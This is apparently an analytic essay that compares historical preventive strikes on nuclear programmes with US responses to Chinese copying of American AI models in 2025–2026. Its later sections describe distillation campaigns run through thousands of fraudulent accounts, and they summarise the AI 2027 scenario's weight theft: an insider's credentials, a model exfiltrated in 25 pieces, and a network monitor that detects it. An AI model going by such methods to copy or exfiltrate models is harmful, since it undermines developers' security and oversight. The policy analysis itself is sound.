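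LeMay was more hopeful about an attack with Soviet support, which he thought could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender. Kennedy was interested enough to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that the Soviet government disliked, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected. In May Bundy raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet ambassador, who refused to discuss it. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against it or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said nuclear weapons would make China "more restrained".

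American officials carried on without him. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would delay the Chinese programme as much as possible. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, suggested sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that his government had backed in 1961. CIA officials had told Chiang that the raid was feasible, and the two governments agreed to set up a joint planning group.

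Robert Johnson of the State Department finished the study that had been missing around the time Kennedy died in November 1963. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia, because the United States could still do far more damage to China than China could do to it. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives him much of the credit for American restraint. Burr and Richelson give several reasons, including that President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid a confrontation before the November 1964 election and that the Soviet Union still would not help. Bundy remained attracted to using force even after reading the study's conclusions.

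China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. American officials kept discussing military action for months, but their leaders no longer thought it workable unless China first attacked one of its neighbours.

### Soviet threats against China

By 1969 China had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs but had few ways to deliver them, and its alliance with the Soviet Union had turned into open hostility. On 2 March Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. About 50 Soviet soldiers died, according to Burr (2001). More fighting followed that spring and summer.

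The Soviet government wanted China to negotiate over the border. It repeatedly offered talks while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, particularly against Chinese nuclear sites, according to CNA's *Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked those sites. American officials had asked Soviet leaders much the same question six years earlier.

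The State Department dismissed Davydov's question as a "curiosity" and judged an attack less likely than not. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security assistant, wrote in the margin of a memorandum that Soviet officials "would not ask such questions lightly". France's foreign minister thought the Soviet Union was only trying to frighten China into talks. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both.

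American specialists on the Soviet Union doubted that a Soviet attack would achieve much, because it could not permanently remove China's military threat. China would still have had its scientists and a huge army along a very long border. Its prime minister, Zhou Enlai, told a Pakistani visitor that China would answer a surprise attack with a war that would "know no boundaries". Some American officials were less worried. William Hyland, on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited Sino-Soviet war would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. But academic consultants to the State Department warned that even a non-nuclear Soviet attack would be very destabilising.

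The threats brought China to negotiate, but they also increased the risk of nuclear war. China put its small nuclear force on full alert, the only time it has done so, and its leaders left Beijing. Talks began in October, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), although the two governments did not settle the dispute for more than a decade.

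State Department analysts thought the Chinese had provoked border clashes to deter a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union could easily have taken the clashes as a reason to attack. Soviet pressure also made Chinese officials more interested in better relations with the United States, which Soviet leaders very much wanted to avoid.

The 1969 crisis between the Soviet Union and China is the closest case to a possible American or Chinese strike over AI, since both countries had nuclear weapons. China's arsenal was tiny then, but it now has several hundred warheads.

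### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The reactor was hard to hide, and Israel expected little retaliation because Iraq was at war with Iran.

Israel knew where the Osirak reactor was but may have misunderstood what it was for. Reiter points out in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. According to the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, recent evidence shows that Iraq wanted it mainly to gain experience, in case it later acquired a better reactor outside international control. France and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could also limit what Iraq did with Osirak, because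 France supplied its fuel and IAEA inspectors would have visited regularly.

After the attack Iraq started a secret weapons programme. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to show that no such programme had existed before. Without the reactor, Iraq had to use a slower and more difficult method, and it ran the new programme badly, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb. According to Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024), Iraq had hidden its new sites much more carefully, so foreign governments learned the details only after that year's Gulf War.

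People who defend the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. It might have had one by then if it had built a larger reactor and escaped inspection. But it would also have needed to decide to build a bomb, and the attack helped persuade it to do so. Suppose, for example, that Iraq had a 30 per cent chance of getting a bomb in 1988 without the attack, and an 80 per cent chance in 1992 with it. The attack would then have made Israel safer for four years and put it in more danger afterwards. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme, so nobody knows how long Iraq would have taken to build a bomb.

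Late in an AI race, a country might be more willing to use force to delay its rival, even if this made the rival more determined in the long run. Its leaders might think that a delay of a few months would decide who reached superintelligence first.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Iran had several enrichment sites, some deep underground. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. A bomb needs about 90 per cent. The news agency JNS reports that the IAEA considers that stock enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. But American intelligence judged through 2025 that Iran's leaders had not ordered a restart of the weapons programme they halted in 2003. As at Osirak, the attackers wanted to destroy the ability to make a bomb before they knew of any decision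 to build one.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. US forces used 14 of the country's largest bunker-busting bombs and about two dozen cruise missiles, according to IDSA's *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor*. Iran responded by attacking Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The war ended after 12 days.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but American officials disagreed about how long Iran would take to recover. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while other officials later said about two years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) notes that the government's 2025 National Security Strategy said the strikes had "significantly degraded" Iran's programme,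 while its 2026 defence strategy said they had "obliterated" it.

Nobody outside Iran could check on the ground, because Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since the strikes. On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency could not account for the 60 per cent uranium either. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a research group in Washington, reports that the IAEA has identified tunnels at Isfahan as one place where Iran stored that uranium.

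Iran agreed on a process for letting inspectors back in, but cancelled the agreement in November 2025 after the IAEA's board passed a resolution pressing Iran to account for its uranium (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their aims this time included destroying its missiles and, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), changing its government. American intelligence said Iran had been trying before the war to recover from the damage done in June. Leventoğlu and Slantchev raised this problem for the bargaining model, which assumes that one war settles the dispute.

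Iran retaliated much more heavily than in 2025. It attacked Israel, American bases across the region and sites in neighbouring countries, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026). Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil and gas, largely stopped as Iran and the United States set up blockades. In April the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, even though the White House said the United States had "razed" Iran's missile arsenal.

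The effect on the nuclear programme is less clear. On 4 March the IAEA said satellite images showed no damage to any building containing nuclear material, though it saw damage at the entrances to the enrichment plant at Natanz. The agency's report after three months of war made no major changes to its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). However, the Institute for Science and International Security found that the strikes had severely set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by destroying facilities and killing key people, according to Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026). Both could be right, since Iran could have lost many of the people and workshops it would need to build a bomb while keeping the uranium.

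A ceasefire in April did not last. In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum to end the war, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a nuclear agreement but missed the deadline. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the referral, and FDD expected them to oppose new penalties in the Security Council too, according to its *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026).

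By October the fighting had eased but not stopped. Salem (2026) reports in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that the two governments were negotiating quietly in November, and that Trump suggested diplomacy could prevent another major round of fighting. Iran still refused to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Stephen notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran also raised the possibility of enriching to 90 per cent.

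The strikes almost certainly delayed Iran's ability to enrich uranium. In November 2025 an Iranian deputy foreign minister said the country was not enriching any. The attack on Osirak led Iraq to start building a bomb, but there is no good evidence so far that the strikes led Iran to do so. In March 2026 the head of the IAEA said it had no evidence of an organised weapons programme, but its inspectors have seen very little since June 2025 and might not know if Iran had started one.

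*Darya Dolzikova comments on US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* says military action can only reduce Iran's nuclear programme "by degrees". A stolen AI model would be harder to eliminate by bombing. Iran's missing uranium weighs almost half a tonne and can't be used in a bomb without enrichment equipment or a way to turn it into metal, while a copy of a model's weights fits on a few drives. An attacker could still slow the thief down by destroying its large data centres, which are easier to find than tunnels.

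### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and used statistics to test what made this more likely. They expected states to consider force when a rival's bomb seemed especially threatening. They thought it would seem more threatening if the two countries had a history of violent conflict or divergent foreign policies, or if the country building the bomb was very autocratic.

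Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack if they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively once it had them. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. The researchers conclude that governments will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough.

The study's finding on retaliation is weak evidence of what the United States or China would do after an AI theft, because the study examined attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Such countries can rarely threaten the attacker's survival. Israel could accept the risk of Iraqi retaliation in 1981 much more easily than the United States could accept the risk of a Soviet nuclear attack in 1962. The finding seems to conflict with the American decision not to attack China, since the Joint Chiefs gave retaliation as one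 of their main reasons, but a general pattern can have exceptions.

A related article in Good Authority, a political science publication, adds that most attacks happened during wars already under way and that peacetime attacks are rare. It also says that news coverage tends to make an attack sound more likely than it is. If AI follows this pattern, a theft would be more dangerous during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime, when attacking a data centre would start a war.

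### Restraint that left no record

Someone who estimated the risk of war from famous cases such as Osirak and Cuba would probably put it too high. Far fewer people know about the meetings in which officials looked at a rival's programme and decided to leave it alone, and nobody can count the occasions when officials never considered force at all.

The American plans against China show that a state can consider force, hold back, and keep this secret for decades. Historians did not publish evidence of the plans until 1988, and Bundy responded that they had been only talk. Foster's account of Kennedy's comments remained classified until 1994. If those documents had stayed secret, it would look as if the United States had simply accepted the Chinese test.

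Nine countries have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and no preventive attack stopped any of them. Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960 without a crisis over preventive attack, which is unsurprising because both were American allies. India and Pakistan are more useful examples because they had fought each other and each had reason to fear the other's bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann tries to correct for the bias of studying only attacks that happened by including those that governments considered but did not carry out, though he can count only the ones that left evidence.

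The bias can also work the other way, because a threat that scared a government into giving up its programme would leave little trace, as would successful sabotage that the victim blamed on bad engineering. It is also hard to tell from the attacks themselves whether force delays a programme, because governments choose their targets. They may attack the most determined countries, which would have rebuilt anyway, or the easiest sites, where an attack works unusually well.

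The same gaps would exist for AI, because a government that found evidence of a serious theft and decided to do nothing would have good reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders therefore can't assume that this has never happened.

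## Copied American models and the US response, 2025 to 2026

Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American models, and a Google engineer copied confidential files about the company's AI computers. Nobody has publicly reported that a state stole the weights of a leading American model, so these cases test only the milder forms of the argument. The US government has responded with prosecutions, protests and export controls, but has not threatened force.

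### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million to train V3, the base model for R1. American companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

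Marc Andreessen, an American technology investor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" six days later. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, reducing the company's value by almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Investors feared that developers who could train good models so cheaply would buy fewer chips. The fear did not last, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

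Many people misunderstood the $5.6 million figure, which, according to DeepSeek's technical report, covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Like Sputnik, R1 was real evidence of what a rival could do, but a poor guide to how the rival had done it.

Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, but little new policy followed. The largest investment announced that month was Stargate, a plan by private companies to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The companies presented it at the White House before the market had reacted to R1. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Navy and the Pentagon banned their staff from using DeepSeek, while the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is harsher than a staff ban because it would force companies with government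 ties to stop dealing with Anthropic.

The US government first tightened its controls on chip exports to China and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence for sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it let the sales resume. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* put this into effect in January 2026, so that officials would review such sales case by case instead of presuming to refuse them.

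People had used the phrase "Sputnik moment" about AI before. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the matches China's Sputnik moment, because in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The matches probably added urgency to a policy already under way, since the government had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016.

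American progress alarmed Chinese experts again in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had acquired "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

### What American companies and agencies allege

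Companies routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. American companies sell access to their models but forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said that others had tried to copy their models through distillation. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) gives Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google's figure of 100,000 queries to Gemini in one campaign. Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

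The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies said that the companies bought access through intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and that distillation was the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement".

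The agencies also judged that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered or paid for the copying. They wrote that companies which distil American models "see significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training, but their summary gives no figure for either. They called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company had copied.

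According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But at least eight of them came out after R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after that period had ended. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even so, the list is poor evidence that the original R1, which shocked investors in January 2025, was a copy.

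### The Chinese replies

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI) did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. DeepSeek had denied an earlier version of the charge, saying that it had trained V3 on data from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). This denial does not rule out unintentional copying, since the web contains a lot of text written by American models.

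The commerce ministry instead defended the technique itself. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the advisory provided no evidence and reports the ministry's claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The two defences are in tension, because if Chinese companies did not copy American models, they have no need to argue that such copying is normal.

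### How much of China's progress comes from copying

Mahmood, an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee in April 2026 that R1 came from the first highly publicised distillation attack, citing a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. But OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from its users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. DeepSeek also published its main method, which was to reward a model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers. Other researchers soon reproduced the basic effect on a small scale.

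Copied text could matter even if it made up a tiny share of a model's training data, because a model learns many of its most valuable skills in the last stages of training, from far less data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion copied tokens would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the total. But it used only about 800,000 examples in one of the final stages of training R1, and Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are twenty times as many.

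DeepSeek's R1 paper includes an experiment that shows how much copying can achieve. The researchers trained a model much smaller than R1 in two separate ways and tested each version on a difficult American mathematics competition for schools. The version that learned by trial and error scored 47 per cent. The version that learned from the 800,000 examples, which DeepSeek's larger models had mostly written, scored 73 per cent, still below R1's own 80 per cent. The researchers concluded that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger models and more trial and error.

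This fits the view of Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, whom Chan quotes as saying that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". It also fits a State Department cable, reported by Dawn, which warned that distilled models seem to match the originals on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance". American officials have argued both that copying threatens the country's lead and that it produces inferior models. Both can be true, because a follower that copies quickly can stay close behind the leader without catching up. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model, released in April 2026, was three to six months behind the best models.

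Events in late 2026 suggest that distillation contributed to Z.AI's progress but does not explain all of it. Anthropic introduced new safeguards against distillation in October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November, Z.AI missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that month, which it probably could not have done if it depended entirely on distillation. The company says GLM-5.4's new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

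Moonshot was worried about chips, and told people that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Anthropic's *2028* also treats chips as the main constraint on Chinese companies, which it credits with world-class talent. On this evidence, copying probably saves Chinese companies months on each model, but access to computing power matters more to them.

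Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. If companies kept their best systems for internal research, as they might late in the race, a rival would have no answers to collect and would have to steal the weights or methods instead.

### Secrets stolen by insiders and hackers

The best-documented theft of American AI secrets for China's benefit is the work of one engineer, Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. From May 2022 he copied confidential documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The documents described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a single supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

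While still employed by Google, Ding became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. While he was in China, he let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in the United States to make it seem that he was working there. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023, more than a year and a half after they began. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

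Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors did not have to prove that China had asked for the files, and Ding seems to have been pursuing his own career. He wrote in his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure on a par with the best in the world. A government could benefit greatly from such a theft without having planned it, which would make it hard for the victim to decide whom to punish.

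Outsiders have obtained secrets too. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of their work. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without links to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024. In March 2023 somebody also posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers, but Meta had not been guarding them as a secret.

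None of these cases is the theft that Aschenbrenner described. But OpenAI kept a much smaller break-in quiet for more than a year, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened.

### Protests and summits in 2026

The White House made its first formal accusation in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models. The government promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about models distilled from American ones, and sent a formal protest to Beijing.

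Uren thought these steps were reasonable but too weak to stop the copying, and compared them to twenty years of ineffective American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. He was disappointed that the memo did not mention chip controls, and suggested that the administration might not want to upset Trump's coming meeting with Xi. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also noted that Trump was due in Beijing the following month and hoped for economic concessions.

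Better evidence for this explanation appeared in June, when Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that a committee of several departments had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025. American firms need a licence to sell goods or technology to a company on that list, and the government usually refuses it. The Commerce Department had not published the additions. It had made no new listings since October 2025, which a researcher told Reuters was the longest gap in more than a decade. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions. China dominates the supply of rare earths, minerals that American defence, car and chip companies need.

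### Kimi K3 and the second Sputnik moment

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports the company's claim that K3's performance approached that of Fable, one of Anthropic's leading models. According to ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026), K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 in one comparison of website programming but trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The three American agencies later alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

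*Another 'DeepSeek moment'* (Liu, 2026) describes revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, though analysts expected demand for computing power to keep growing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed American regulation. Kratsios said that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips. By late July China was publicly warning the United States about threatened sanctions, according to the China Daily headline *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

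In response to the same model, one official called for lighter rules at home and another accused a Chinese company of breaking the law. Others urged restraint. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary, argued that banning Chinese models would put American researchers at a disadvantage, since everyone else could still use them, and would undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. Nearly 200 American start-ups also asked the government not to cut off their access to these models. Unlike Sputnik in 1957, the Chinese models that alarm the US government are tools that many American companies depend on.

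On 19 September Trump said he would create an "AI Force", which he likened to the Space Force, the newest branch of the armed services. In ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026), he describes its purpose as looking out for the "bad" aspects of AI, while calling fears about the technology a hoax. He did not explain what the force would do, and a new armed service would need an act of Congress. This was his most military-sounding announcement, but nothing in it connected the force to Chinese copying.

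### The chip rule of November 2026

The strongest government measure came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The rule restricts supplies to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a higher risk that buyers would divert them. The department skipped the usual period of public comment.

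John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Trump had made the H200, an older but still powerful chip, available to China for a fee.

The rule does not punish anyone for distillation, and the government might have issued it anyway. But Moonshot's own forecast suggests that it could do more than the April protests to slow the companies accused of copying. The rule also shows that the administration's reluctance to provoke Beijing had limits.

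### Anthropic's proposals and its pause

Anthropic wanted the government to go further. Its paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, disrupts distillation and spreads American AI abroad, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese companies catch up or even take the lead with the help of American chips.

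Like Aschenbrenner, the paper warns that a close race would discourage caution, and adds that governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will go best when the United States is well ahead. The company would profit from restrictions on its competitors.

The paper argues that neither side can win the competition for good, which should make a Chinese leader less desperate. But it also argues that an advantage in computing power leads to better algorithms and then to a durable lead, and it predicts that AI will alter the military balance. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that the first scenario is a threat to prevent, which is the problem Katzke and Futerman identified.

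On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic faced a small version of Aschenbrenner's dilemma over whether to wait for better security.

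Six weeks is 15 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to nine months. The lead should shrink by much less than that, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its American competitors have not stopped. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The pause shows only that a leading company will give up a little time for security.

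### Why the response has stayed mild

The measures can be arranged by how directly they threaten China.

| Rung | Measures in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-protection | Anthropic's safeguards against distillation and its training delay |
| Legal action | Ding's prosecution |
| Accusation and protest | The April memo, cable and protest to Beijing; the September advisory |
| Limits on Chinese products | Navy and Pentagon bans on DeepSeek |
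| Economic pressure | The November chip rule, after looser rules on the H200; no blacklisting over distillation as of October |
| Covert sabotage | None publicly known |
| Military threat | None publicly known; the AI Force has no announced role against China |

Trade is the best-documented reason for US restraint. Reuters' sources say officials held back the Entity List additions to avoid escalation, and China could have retaliated in ways that would hurt American industry within weeks. This explains why the government held off on economic penalties for so long, but not why it made no military threats, an option few people seem to have considered.

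Distillation itself gives the United States little reason to make threats. It takes place over months and through thousands of accounts, so the American lead has not suddenly disappeared. In the bargaining model, the victim's chance of winning a later war has barely changed. The wrong is also hard to explain to the public, because the agencies call distillation a legitimate technique and accuse the Chinese companies mainly of breaking terms of use. The victims can also respond at home with better safeguards. If these did help to delay GLM-5.5, they achieved more than any threat so far, at almost no risk.

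Bessent's public remarks suggest how this could change. At about the time he said that China could never get ahead by distilling American models, he told another audience that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", as Chen and Li report. An official who believes both would think the stakes are enormous but the danger of losing is small. If China stole an automated AI researcher, that official would no longer think the danger was small, and would still think the stakes were enormous.

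American policy may also be making that theft more attractive. Chinese companies have stayed close to the leaders partly by collecting answers from American models and renting American chips, and in late 2026 the United States was making both harder. A government that sees its companies falling behind and has lost the easier ways to catch up has more reason to order its spies to try to steal model weights, although China could do less with stolen weights if it had fewer chips.

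## Stolen models in the AI 2027 scenario and in crisis exercises

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a leading model's weights, so anyone studying the consequences has to imagine them. The most detailed scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account published in April 2025 in which China steals an American model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance. Other researchers have put experts and members of Congress through invented crises to see how they respond.

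### The theft in AI 2027

The leading American company in the scenario is the fictional OpenBrain, and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China's leader responds by merging the country's AI research and sending most new chips to one heavily guarded site beside a nuclear power station.

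In AI 2027, Chinese spies already pass on some of OpenBrain's methods. They think they could also steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1, which would speed up their research by nearly half, and waiting for a better model that they might not be able to steal. They wait, and in February 2027 they take Agent-2, which can triple the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. A thief who expects only one chance has a reason to strike late, which is when Aschenbrenner thought a theft would do the most harm.

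The thieves use the credentials of an insider, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. They copy the model in 25 pieces from 25 servers. Each piece leaves the data centre in under five minutes, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. AI 2027 describes a model with 5 trillion parameters and gives the file's size as 2.5 terabytes. At the stated precision, a model that large would normally take up 10 terabytes, but each piece would still be out within 20 minutes.

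In AI 2027, an AI system that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable, and the American government never has to wonder whether a theft took place, what the thieves took or who sent them. Real discoveries have been much slower and less clear. Google took more than a year and a half to notice that Linwei Ding was uploading its files, and he seems to have been working mainly for himself.

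The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is already in the guarded site, which has no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. OpenBrain adds soldiers and intelligence officers to its security team and closes most of its fast external connections, so stealing the next model the same way would take more than three months. One spy keeps passing methods to Beijing until August, when the government starts wiretapping OpenBrain's employees.

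### How the theft leads to plans for war

By August DeepCent is two months behind instead of six, although it does research at only half OpenBrain's pace. OpenBrain has twice as much computing power. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in the earlier toy example, that advantage would rebuild a lead of about 2.5 months in the six months after the theft, which is close to the scenario's two-month gap.

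After a successful theft, China is two months behind OpenBrain instead of six, but the gap in what their AI can do has grown. In mid-2026, six months of OpenBrain's work was worth at most about nine months of progress at the pace of human researchers alone. By the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems speed up algorithmic research 10 to 25 times, so two months of work is worth at least 20 months at that pace.

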